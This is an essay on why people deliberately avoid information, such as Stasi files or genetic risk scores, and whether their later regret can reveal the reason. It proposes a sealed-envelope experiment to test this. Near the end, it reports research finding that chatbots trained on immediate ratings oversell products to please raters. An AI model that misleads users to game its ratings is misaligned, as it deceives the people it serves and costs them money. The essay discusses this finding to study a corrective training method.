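The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on millions of people. A law passed at the end of 1991 let people read their own files. In *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation*, Hertwig and Ellerbrock (2022) estimate that most people who think they may have a file have never asked to see it. They surveyed 134 such people and interviewed 22 others for two hours on average.

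The most common reason, which 78% gave, was that the information was no longer relevant. But of the 105 people who said so, all but one gave other reasons too, and 73 thought that a friend, relative or colleague might have been an informer. One man, who had filled in the application more than once without sending it, blamed the paperwork but almost immediately added that he did not want to read who had betrayed him. He suspected his former partner. If people's stated reasons can hide others even in a long and sympathetic interview, their stated regrets may too.

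Some interviewees feared that the file would confirm their suspicions about a particular person, but none of them mentioned that it might clear that person. If they never considered that possibility, they may not feel a regret that the dread explanation predicts. A woman who has suspected her sister for thirty years may have missed a chance to trust her again, but she can't regret that if she never thought the file might clear her sister.

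The study also couldn't find many people who regretted not looking, because it excluded anyone who had applied to see their file, including those who applied because they regretted leaving it unread. At least one participant did waver, reconsidering his decision at eighty after he heard a woman of his generation describe her experience.

About 22% said they had stayed away partly because they knew people who regretted reading their files. Lewandowski (2026), in *‘I’d rather not have known this’*, mentions someone who wished they had not seen their mother's file, which documented her suicide in words and photographs. But someone who finds only dull reports has no story to pass on, so people who hear about the files from friends probably overestimate how often readers regret looking.

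### Who learns the truth later?

Recent studies mostly measure regret among people who got the information. Martyn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Patients offered genomic testing for rare disease and cancer*, followed 1,690 patients in Melbourne, of whom 142 declined testing. They recorded why 74 of these people declined, but measured regret only among patients who had received results, 10% of whom had moderate or high regret. *Impact of diagnostic genetic testing for familial dementia* likewise found little regret among patients three months after they got their results.

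Lewandowski studied the opposite regret by asking 141 people about something they wished they had never learned. One had discovered an old infidelity and wrote, "If I hadn't found out, we would probably still be together." Regrets about old discoveries were no weaker than regrets about recent ones. But Lewandowski recruited only people who had such a regret, so the study can't show how common the regret is, or whether people who chose not to look are glad.

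None of these studies took a group of people who had avoided information and followed them until they learned the truth. The one person in Paris is the closest case. In the tables for Ruth, Martin and Elena, almost all the evidence belongs in the "No news yet" column, where every explanation is consistent with either regret or endorsement, depending on what the person takes into account. We therefore can't tell from the Australian result whether dread, self-image or something else kept those women from looking.

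People who eventually find out may also be unusual. The Psychologist's *We have a strong urge to find out what might have been* (2021) describes experiments by Lily FitzGibbon and colleagues in which people earned money by inflating a balloon on a screen without bursting it. After banking their winnings, they asked 46% of the time to see how much further they could have inflated the balloon. When they had to pay to see, they still asked 18% of the time, although the answer was useless for later rounds and usually made them feel worse. Similarly, someone who opens a file after thirty years may be more curious than most people who left theirs closed, or may already regret having waited.

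### Remembering the odds wrongly

Suppose that researchers did trace Ruth at fifty-five and asked her to judge her refusal by what she knew at thirty. She would have to remember her odds correctly, and hindsight bias would get in the way. After a diagnosis, she might remember thinking that she was 80% likely to be a carrier. After a long healthy life, she might remember only 20%. If we use the numbers from the dread example, and keep her years of doubt equally unpleasant throughout, her regret at refusing would be:

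| Risk she remembers having | Past feelings count | Only lasting results count |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, after good news | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 50%, the true figure | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 80%, after bad news | −2.6 | 2.4 |

Suppose someone who avoided information later learns it and is asked whether she was right not to look, given what she knew then. If she remembered accurately what she knew, her answer would be the same whatever the news. Hindsight bias leads her to judge partly by what she knows now while believing that she is judging by what she knew then. After bad news, this increases her regret, as people usually expect, if she counts only lasting results. But if she counts the dread she escaped, it makes her more certain that she was right not to look.

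Ruth might remember the odds perfectly and still judge her choice by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey called this outcome bias in a 1988 paper. In one of their experiments, people read about a surgeon's decision to perform a risky heart operation. They knew the odds the surgeon had faced, yet rated the decision as worse if the patient died. Outcome bias would increase Ruth's regret if she were diagnosed and reduce it if she stayed healthy, whatever her motive had been.

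Outcome bias complicates interpreting the most natural pattern, in which people who fall ill regret not looking and people who stay well do not. We derived that pattern for someone who refused out of dread and now counts only lasting results, but outcome bias could produce it among people with any motive. It would be more informative if healthy people regretted refusing more than ill people did, because outcome bias pushes in the opposite direction.

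### Making peace with a choice

People are also good at defending what they have done. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert and colleagues (2004) asked subway passengers how they would feel about missing a train. They expected much more regret and self-blame after a near miss than after a clear miss, and overestimated the difference. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues similarly found in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error* that people underestimated how readily they would rationalise their losses.

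Rationalising lowers reported regret after both good and bad news. It should do so for people who looked as well as for people who didn't, and it may partly explain why so many of the Australian women with scores reported no regret. The women without scores may have found their choice harder to rationalise, since refusing to gather information is hard to defend as a careful decision. They were also answering researchers who had offered them the score.

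Overpredicting regret is a different kind of error because it affects what people expect to feel rather than what they feel afterwards. It can make someone refuse a test to avoid a regret that would have been mild. It also means we shouldn't treat the regret people imagine in a survey as a measure of the regret they would feel. But people don't always overpredict regret. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people overestimated how much regret they would feel after a failed negotiation, while students who got better marks than expected slightly underestimated theirs.

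People may not regret a choice later because they misremember what they did. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (2020), Ryan Carlson and colleagues had people divide money with strangers and later recall how much they had given. People tended to remember being more generous than they had been, even when an accurate answer earned them money. The error occurred mainly among those who had given less than they themselves thought fair.

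This might affect someone like Martin. If he thinks a decent man would have scanned the packet, he may falsely remember scanning it or buying the free-range chicken. Either error would lead him to report less regret than he would if he remembered accurately. Carlson and colleagues also found that the error disappeared when people did not feel responsible for having been unfair. Ignorance might therefore protect Martin's memory as well as his self-image. If "I didn't know" already excuses him, he has less reason to forget what he bought than a man who scanned the packet and still bought the cheap chicken.

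### Getting used to bad news

Illness and disability often make people less unhappy than they expected. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, argue that people overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them, partly because they don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of it. As Ruth gets used to her diagnosis, her regret about refusing the test may lessen.

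It also affects the other half of the comparison, the life in which Ruth learned the truth at thirty. She can only imagine the dread she would have felt, and if she overestimates it, as people usually do, she will endorse her refusal too readily.

A study of Huntington's disease suggests that this could be a large mistake. Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed 135 people in a Canadian testing programme. Of these, 37 learned that their risk was higher than they had thought, 58 learned that it was lower, and the other 40 had the same risk as before. After a year, the people with good news and those with bad news were both less depressed than the people whose risk had not changed. Wiggins and colleagues did not measure regret, though, and people who volunteer for testing may cope with bad news better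 than Ruth would.

People may struggle to get used to uncertainty because it could still end. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Dylan Smith and colleagues followed patients who had to wear an external pouch after bowel surgery. For some the change was permanent, while others expected surgeons to reverse it. Over six months, the permanent group grew more satisfied with their lives, but the others did not.

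People who decline a test result can still change their minds, but people who have seen one can't unlearn it. If people adjust more easily to situations they can't change, those who declined should report more regret for as long as they still don't know, whatever their motive was. This could explain part of the difference between 38 and 9 in the Australian study. It fits the British survey less well, because the people waiting for their genome results were also uncertain but had little regret. However, they had already done all they could to get an answer, while a woman who has declined a score may have to decide again every time she thinks about it.

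### Being glad for the wrong reason

Giving Ruth an accurate memory and a fair estimate of how she would have coped could in principle correct all these errors. But it would not solve a problem philosophers have raised, which is that refusing the test may have helped to make Ruth the person who now judges the refusal.

Suppose she had a daughter at thirty-two, without knowing whether she was a carrier. If she had taken the test, she would have had no children, or a different child at a different time. At fifty-five she loves her daughter and can't wish she had never existed. So she is glad she refused the test, even though she is now ill.

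Elizabeth Harman examined this kind of gladness in a 2009 paper on what she calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. One of her examples, taken from Parfit, is a teenage girl deciding whether to have a baby now or wait until she can give a child a better start in life. If she has the baby now, she will love it and be glad she had it. Harman argues that this later gladness would be perfectly reasonable, but that the girl should still wait. A parent can reasonably prefer the life that contains her actual child even if that life was not the better choice beforehand. So Ruth's endorsement may be sincere, well informed and reasonable, and still provide no evidence about whether refusing was wise, let alone why she refused.

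One reply is that we can ask Ruth why she is glad. Her gladness is at least some evidence about dread if she says "because I had twenty-five calm years", but not if she says "because of my daughter". Love for a child should also have a similar effect on people with good and bad news. As Parfit points out, even a short delay in conceiving leads to a different child, so a good result could have prevented this particular daughter's birth as easily as a bad one. If Ruth's attachment lowers her regret by 20 points, her regret falls from 3 to −17 after good news and from −4 to −24 after bad news. She endorses her refusal in both cases, but the difference between them is still 7 points. Comparing people with different news could therefore reveal the pattern even when nobody regrets refusing. The reply works less well if the daughter is also at risk, since bad news would then change how Ruth feels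 about having had her.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul worries about people who can't compare the two lives at all. Paul calls an experience transformative if you can't know what it is like without having it and it also changes what you care about. In Paul's best-known example, you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love their new lives and would never go back, but they are judging with vampires' tastes. You can't tell from their enthusiasm whether the change would be good by your present standards.

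Learning that you will develop a fatal disease could be transformative in this sense. NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington's* (2026) reports on a review of eight studies in which people felt trapped in fear and uncertainty before testing. Afterwards, many described a renewed sense of identity and control over their lives. If testing changes people this much, the low regret of those who looked partly reflects values they gained by looking. Ruth has the opposite difficulty, because at fifty-five she has never lived as someone who has known since she was thirty. The Australian averages of 38 and 9 may therefore come from two groups that judged by different standards.

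Paul's argument is a serious objection to using later regret to decide which choice was better, but a weaker objection to using it to learn why someone did not look. For that, Ruth doesn't need to know what her life would have been like if she had taken the test. She needs to remember what she expected from not knowing and to say whether she got it, which she can judge from experience. If she refused the test to have a calm decade and then lay awake through most of it, she can regret refusing even though she never experienced the alternative.

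## Could any pattern of regret tell the explanations apart?

People who refuse information to escape dread and people who refuse it to protect their self-image should come to regret it in the same circumstances, so even perfect records of who regretted what would not separate these two explanations. The other explanations predict more distinctive patterns of regret, but for each one, a competing explanation can predict a similar pattern. We may learn more by asking when people who refused information begin to want it.

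### The predictions side by side

The table lists the regrets of Ruth, Martin, Elena and Tom. Good and bad news again mean news that is better or worse than the person expected. The entries follow from models of avoidance, but the researchers who built those models did not derive the entries themselves.

| Why the person didn't look | What the later judge counts | Still uninformed | Good news | Bad news |
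|---|---|---|---|---|
| To escape dread | Past feelings and results | Endorses | Regrets | Endorses |
| To escape dread | Only lasting results | Regrets | Neither | Regrets |
| To protect self-image | Self-image and results | Endorses | Regrets | Endorses |
| To protect self-image | Only results, as valued then | Endorses | Neither | Endorses |
| To resist temptation | What the planning self wanted | Endorses | Endorses if moderately good, regrets if very good | Neither |
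| To give in to temptation | What the planning self wanted | Regrets | Neither | Regrets |
| Self-deception, not yet seen through | Past feelings and results | Neither | Neither | Endorses |
| Self-deception, not yet seen through | Only lasting results | Neither | Neither | Regrets |
| Self-deception, seen through | How the person chose | Regrets | Regrets | Regrets |

Clara has no row because her regret depends on what other people find out. The student who wanted to stay motivated belongs with Elena, except that the student is most glad after moderately bad news.

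One person's answer usually fits several explanations. A woman who is ill and wishes she had looked may have refused out of dread, deceived herself, or wanted an excuse to indulge. If she is ill but glad she didn't look, the explanation could be dread, self-image or self-deception.

Dread and self-image produce the same answers because both make good news worth hearing. Write p for the person's chance of bad news and R for her regret after each kind of news. Since she chose to refuse, her average regret must be negative if she counts the same things later:

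p × R(bad) + (1 − p) × R(good) < 0

If good news would have been better than doubt, R(good) is positive, so R(bad) has to be negative. This holds whether the good news would have brought relief or a clear conscience.

The formula also rules out her regretting the refusal after both kinds of news. If we ignore cases in which looking would have changed nothing, three patterns remain: she regrets it only after good news, only after bad news, or not at all. Since there are four explanations, at least two must share a pattern.

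The size of the regret doesn't help much either. Ruth's regret after good news was three-quarters the size of her endorsement after bad news, while Martin's was four times the size. This gap mostly reflects their different odds of bad news, rather than a difference between dread and self-image. The formula implies that the ratio must be less than p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of bad news. That limit is 1 for Ruth, who had a 50% chance, and 9 for Martin, who had a 90% chance. A frightened patient with a 90% risk could easily have Martin's ratio.

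### Being glad after good news

Elena's pattern is easier to recognise. She expected a 66% risk, learned at fifty that it had been 50%, and was glad she hadn't known earlier, because she would have started smoking if she had. Ruth and Martin would both regret refusing if the news turned out to be good. So if someone is glad she missed good news, she may have been protecting herself from temptation.

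The best objection is that Elena may simply have enjoyed the suspense. Brown and Walasek mention a study by Loewenstein in which people would pay more for a kiss in three days than for one right away. They also mention evidence from Chew and Ho that hope is stronger when a gain is unlikely. Elena had a 10% chance of very good news, which is the kind of unlikely gain that people might enjoy hoping for.

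We can tell the two motives apart by comparing regret across more than two kinds of news. Elena regrets her refusal if her risk was 10% and doesn't mind either way if it was 90%. Someone who enjoyed the suspense enough should be glad in all three cases. Researchers who sorted the results into just "good" and "bad" would miss this difference.

Trimmer and colleagues distinguish between not wanting to know something and not wanting to use it, which suggests another way to tell the explanations apart. Suppose somebody could arrange in advance that Elena could smoke only if her risk was 10%. Taking the test would then be worth 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 points, to her planning self, so she would take it. A person who enjoyed the suspense would still refuse, because restricting her later choices would not preserve the suspense.

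### Regretting the choice whatever the news

The other distinctive pattern is that people who have recognised their own self-deception should criticise how they made their choice as much after good news as after bad.

Guilt can produce the same pattern. Suppose Martin learns that the birds were fine but still thinks he should have scanned the packet, because it was wrong to risk their suffering to save money. His regret doesn't depend on the news, yet he may never have deceived himself, because he may have known all along that he didn't want to find out.

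To rule out guilt, researchers could check whether a person later withdraws her old explanation for refusing the information, since Martin can feel guilty without withdrawing his explanation. They would need to record the explanation when she refuses. This check is more useful than studying only choices that affect nobody else, because few important choices are like that. Even Ruth's blood test matters to her brother and any children she has.

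Regret of this kind can also point to other mistakes. *Normative assumptions*, an essay on how we judge each other's rationality, suggests that we see ourselves as partly irrational when we regret our actions rather than their outcomes, as in "Why didn't I stop to think?" The would-be student who procrastinated could ask that without having deceived herself.

### When people start wanting to know

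To regret not looking, a person has to compare the life she had with one she can only imagine. Asking whether she would like to look now is easier. She should start wanting the information once ignorance no longer gives her the benefit she avoided the information to get, and when that happens depends on her motive.

If Ruth refused out of dread, she should become interested once the wait is over, because in the dread example a test remained slightly worse than doubt until the wait ended. Martin should become interested after the last choice that could reveal his character, for instance when he stops buying chicken. Elena should become interested after her last temptation, perhaps when a new medicine makes cigarettes taste disgusting.

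These predictions don't depend on whether past feelings count, and they separate dread from self-image, which regret cannot do.

Grossman and van der Weele found that more people looked after committing to a choice than before it, apparently out of curiosity. Fifteen of the people who committed first had said they would give up money only if it helped the other player. They had nothing to hide and would learn the answer anyway from their own pay, yet only 27% of them declined to look, almost the same share as among those who took the larger sum in both cases. So once people no longer have a use for ignorance, most want to know, but more than a quarter may never care enough to look.

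Interest can also return for reasons unrelated to these moments. Trimmer and colleagues describe a model by Golman and Loewenstein in which a bad result hurts partly because it makes a person think about it more. A man who rarely thinks about HIV may refuse a test for that reason. If something keeps reminding him of HIV, he may take the test, because a bad result would then add less to how much he thinks about it.

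People may also choose a convenient time to be upset. In *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst* (2026), Yaniv Shani and Marcel Zeelenberg argue that people sometimes delay painful truths to manage their emotions, and at other times seek out painful, useless truths to end uncertainty. *TAU study*, a summary of their review by American Friends of Tel Aviv University, describes people who would rather not check medical results before a vacation. They may look as soon as they get home, although the illness they dread is still ahead of them.

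In ordinary life, the three moments also tend to happen at about the same time. If Ruth becomes interested in the test at sixty, she may by then have stopped worrying about the disease, finished making decisions that affect her family, and spent or saved most of her money. To find out which of these mattered, someone would have to separate them on purpose.

### An experiment with sealed envelopes

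One way to do so would be to give each participant a sealed envelope containing the number 10, 50 or 90. Everyone knows that 10% of the envelopes contain a 10, 40% a 50 and 50% a 90, so the average is 66, as it was for Elena. The number is the percentage chance that something bad will happen in each of three weekly sessions, which come in random order:

- **Typing.** Participants can leave a tedious job half an hour early. If they do, they risk losing $10 from their final pay.
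- **Sharing.** A stranger may lose $5. Participants can give up $1 to prevent it.
- **Noise.** Participants sit for ten minutes in a room where a very unpleasant noise may start.

Before the first session and after each one, participants must choose between opening the envelope and keeping it shut. They also state the most they would pay for their choice. A computer then draws a price. If the price is no higher than the amount they stated, they get their choice at that price, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Clicking past the question accounted for much of the avoidance in earlier experiments, but here participants can't keep the envelope shut that way.

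Participants can't tell from the sessions which number is in their envelope. If a participant hears the noise, the chance that her envelope contains a 90 rises from 50% to about 68%, so she still has something to learn. The researchers wait until the end to pay everyone and settle the strangers' losses.

The researchers would also add three control groups, each removing one motive and changing as little else as possible. In one, the noise never starts. In another, a computer decides who leaves early. In the third, the $1 comes from another participant, so nobody needs an excuse for being selfish. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* used a control of this last kind because the usual method, comparing how many people avoid information with how many are selfish when informed, can mislead in both directions. Selfish people may also avoid information to feel better about themselves, while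 generous people may avoid it because they are confused or not paying attention.

The explanations make these predictions:

| Explanation | When avoiders should start opening | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Escaping dread | After the noise session | People avoid the number just as much when they know there will be no noise |
| Protecting self-image | After the sharing session | People avoid it just as much when the $1 isn't theirs |
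| Resisting temptation | After the typing session | People who stayed at work and had a 50 wish they had known |
| Giving in to temptation | After the typing session | People who left early and had a 90 are glad they didn't know |
| Self-deception | After the noise session, if they wanted comfort | People who avoid the number don't underestimate it |
| Fear of regret | Not at all, and less after each choice | People open more readily once their choices are behind them |

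Elena and Tom both avoid the number because of the typing session, so timing can't distinguish them. But Elena stays at work and Tom leaves early, and their regrets should also differ. Researchers can therefore use the two measures together, timing to separate dread from self-image and regret to separate resisting temptation from giving in to it.

Timing also can't separate dread from comforting self-deception, because a false belief that the noise is unlikely is pleasant only until the noise session ends. To tell them apart, the researchers could ask some participants to guess their number and pay them for accuracy. Honest avoiders should guess 66 on average, while people who have convinced themselves they are lucky should guess lower. A control group that was not allowed to open the envelopes would show whether people are generally bad at such estimates.

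The prediction about fear of regret comes from *Regret and Information Avoidance*, which models a person who weighs the pain of learning that her past choices were wrong against the usefulness of the information for future ones. She wants fewer options before the information arrives and more afterwards. She should therefore become less interested in her envelope after the typing and sharing sessions, when it can reveal her mistakes but no longer help her avoid them.

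A sudden rise in opening after a session might occur only because the session reminded people of the envelope. The control groups provide a check on this because they sit through similar sessions. If people who had no reason to fear the noise were also more likely to open their envelopes after that session, the rise would be due to attention rather than relief from dread. People who open their envelopes because they are tired of not knowing should do so at about the same rate after any session.

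### Asking about regret in the experiment

Anyone who opens her envelope in the second week can't take part in a test of later disclosure, so only half the participants would get repeated offers to open it. The rest would decide once, before the first session. After the last session, the researchers would open half of the remaining envelopes at random, so that the people who learned the truth wouldn't just be the curious ones.

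Participants would know about the random opening from the start. This shouldn't matter to people who wanted calm, an excuse or protection from temptation, since they would already have had what they wanted by the time of the opening. It could matter to people who fear regret, because they might look sooner if they expected to learn the number anyway.

The researchers would then ask what participants would pay to have opened the envelope at the beginning, or to have kept it shut. The question needs two versions. In the hypothetical version, participants would count everything, including how the three weeks felt. The other would cover only the typing session, and participants could pay real money to replace what they earned in it with the average earnings of people who had the same number and opened their envelopes at the start.

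The real offer can change only lasting results, so it sets the standard of judgement. If everyone who finds a 50 leaves early, they lose an average of $5 each, so Elena should pay up to $5 to keep her own result. If she also counts the half hour off she missed, which is worth $3 to her, her endorsement falls to $2, as it did when she judged as her planning self.

A similar offer for the sharing session would cause a problem, because it would put Martin back in the choice he avoided. If he learns that the stranger was at high risk and is offered the chance to undo the loss for $1, he might pay because refusing would make him look heartless to himself. The researchers would mistake this for regret. They could only ask him hypothetically whether he would rather have known.

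The experiment would also need many participants. If 3,000 people took part, 1,500 of them would decide only once. If 40% of those kept their envelopes shut, opening half of the shut envelopes would leave 300 people to ask about regret, and only about 30 of them would have a 10. That is a small group for detecting the regret that separates Elena from someone who enjoys suspense.

Participants shouldn't hear what others chose. *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) studies people who look forward to or dread their own future outcomes, and predicts that avoidance can encourage more avoidance when one person's ignorance harms others' prospects. The more serious limitation is that ten minutes of noise is a poor substitute for a fatal disease. The experiment could show that people avoid information for a particular reason, but it couldn't show that Ruth avoided it for that reason.

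### Could any behaviour settle the question?

A more general objection is that any behaviour fits any motive if we allow for the right mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions, including any mistakes. Her behaviour is p(R). For any behaviour and any R, some planner produces that behaviour from R, so Ruth may want calm and pursue it sensibly, or want above all to know and consistently act against that desire. Preferring the simpler account doesn't help, because reversing both what she wants and how she pursues it gives an account that is about as simple and predicts the same behaviour. To choose between the accounts, we need assumptions about what people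 want or how they go wrong that behaviour alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

Ruth can't settle the matter by telling us what she regrets, because telling us is also an action, and it too could reflect a mistake or another aim. *Normative assumptions regret*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a person who randomly gets either a sword or an iPhone, and says she is happy if she gets the sword but unhappy if she gets the iPhone. If we assume that expressed regret is accurate, she prefers the sword. That assumption may be reasonable, but we can't prove it from her words, since she might be hiding her real feelings from the relative who gave her the present.

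Even if we accept her regret as accurate, we still don't know how rational she is. She might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that she tells the truth. The post suggests giving her some control over which present she gets. If she tries to get the sword and then says she is happy with it, the simplest explanation is that she wanted it and acted rationally. The envelope experiment relies on a similar agreement between when people open the envelope and what they later say about having kept it shut.

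Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person decides. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but she bases the decision on different evidence. Similarly, changing one stake at a time in the envelope experiment would show what people respond to. This still assumes that people respond to things because they care about them, but few would object to that.

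The problem also becomes easier once we limit the mistakes a person can make. *Regret and Information Avoidance* shows that, if people follow the rules of its model, their choices reveal exactly how much weight they give to regret. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver who doesn't notice everything on the road. The usual method couldn't reproduce the driver's behaviour by changing only what the driver wanted, so the effect of limited attention didn't look like a preference. Such results depend on the assumptions, though. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning to get what they want, and proves that an observer can reliably infer their preferences in some settings but not in others.

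Research on training AI systems offers some support for trusting hindsight. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, and a customer who rates a shopping chatbot straight after the conversation may reward it for making a product sound better than it is. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead collected ratings after showing the rater a simulated outcome of the purchase. Language models played the customers during training, but 200 people tried the finished chatbots. Straight after the conversation, they were about equally satisfied with a conventionally trained chatbot and one trained on hindsight ratings, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their needs, average satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the conventional chatbot but was almost unchanged for the other, at 3.71. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers returned the product, was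 64% for the conventional chatbot and 23% for the other.

This is good evidence that people judge better once they know how things turned out, if their original mistake was a wrong forecast. It is weaker evidence about motives. Liang and colleagues assume in their proof that the judge has fixed preferences and makes only random errors, which excludes most of the reasons people avoid information. People who bought nothing learned nothing further, so the study can't show how many of them were wrong not to buy. The Australian women who still didn't have their risk scores when they answered were in a similar position.

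The shoppers also had a clear standard to judge by, because the researchers had told them what they needed, such as a television with 8K resolution. Nobody gave Ruth a list of requirements, so even after learning that she is ill, she has to decide for herself whether twenty-five calm years count in favour of her refusal.
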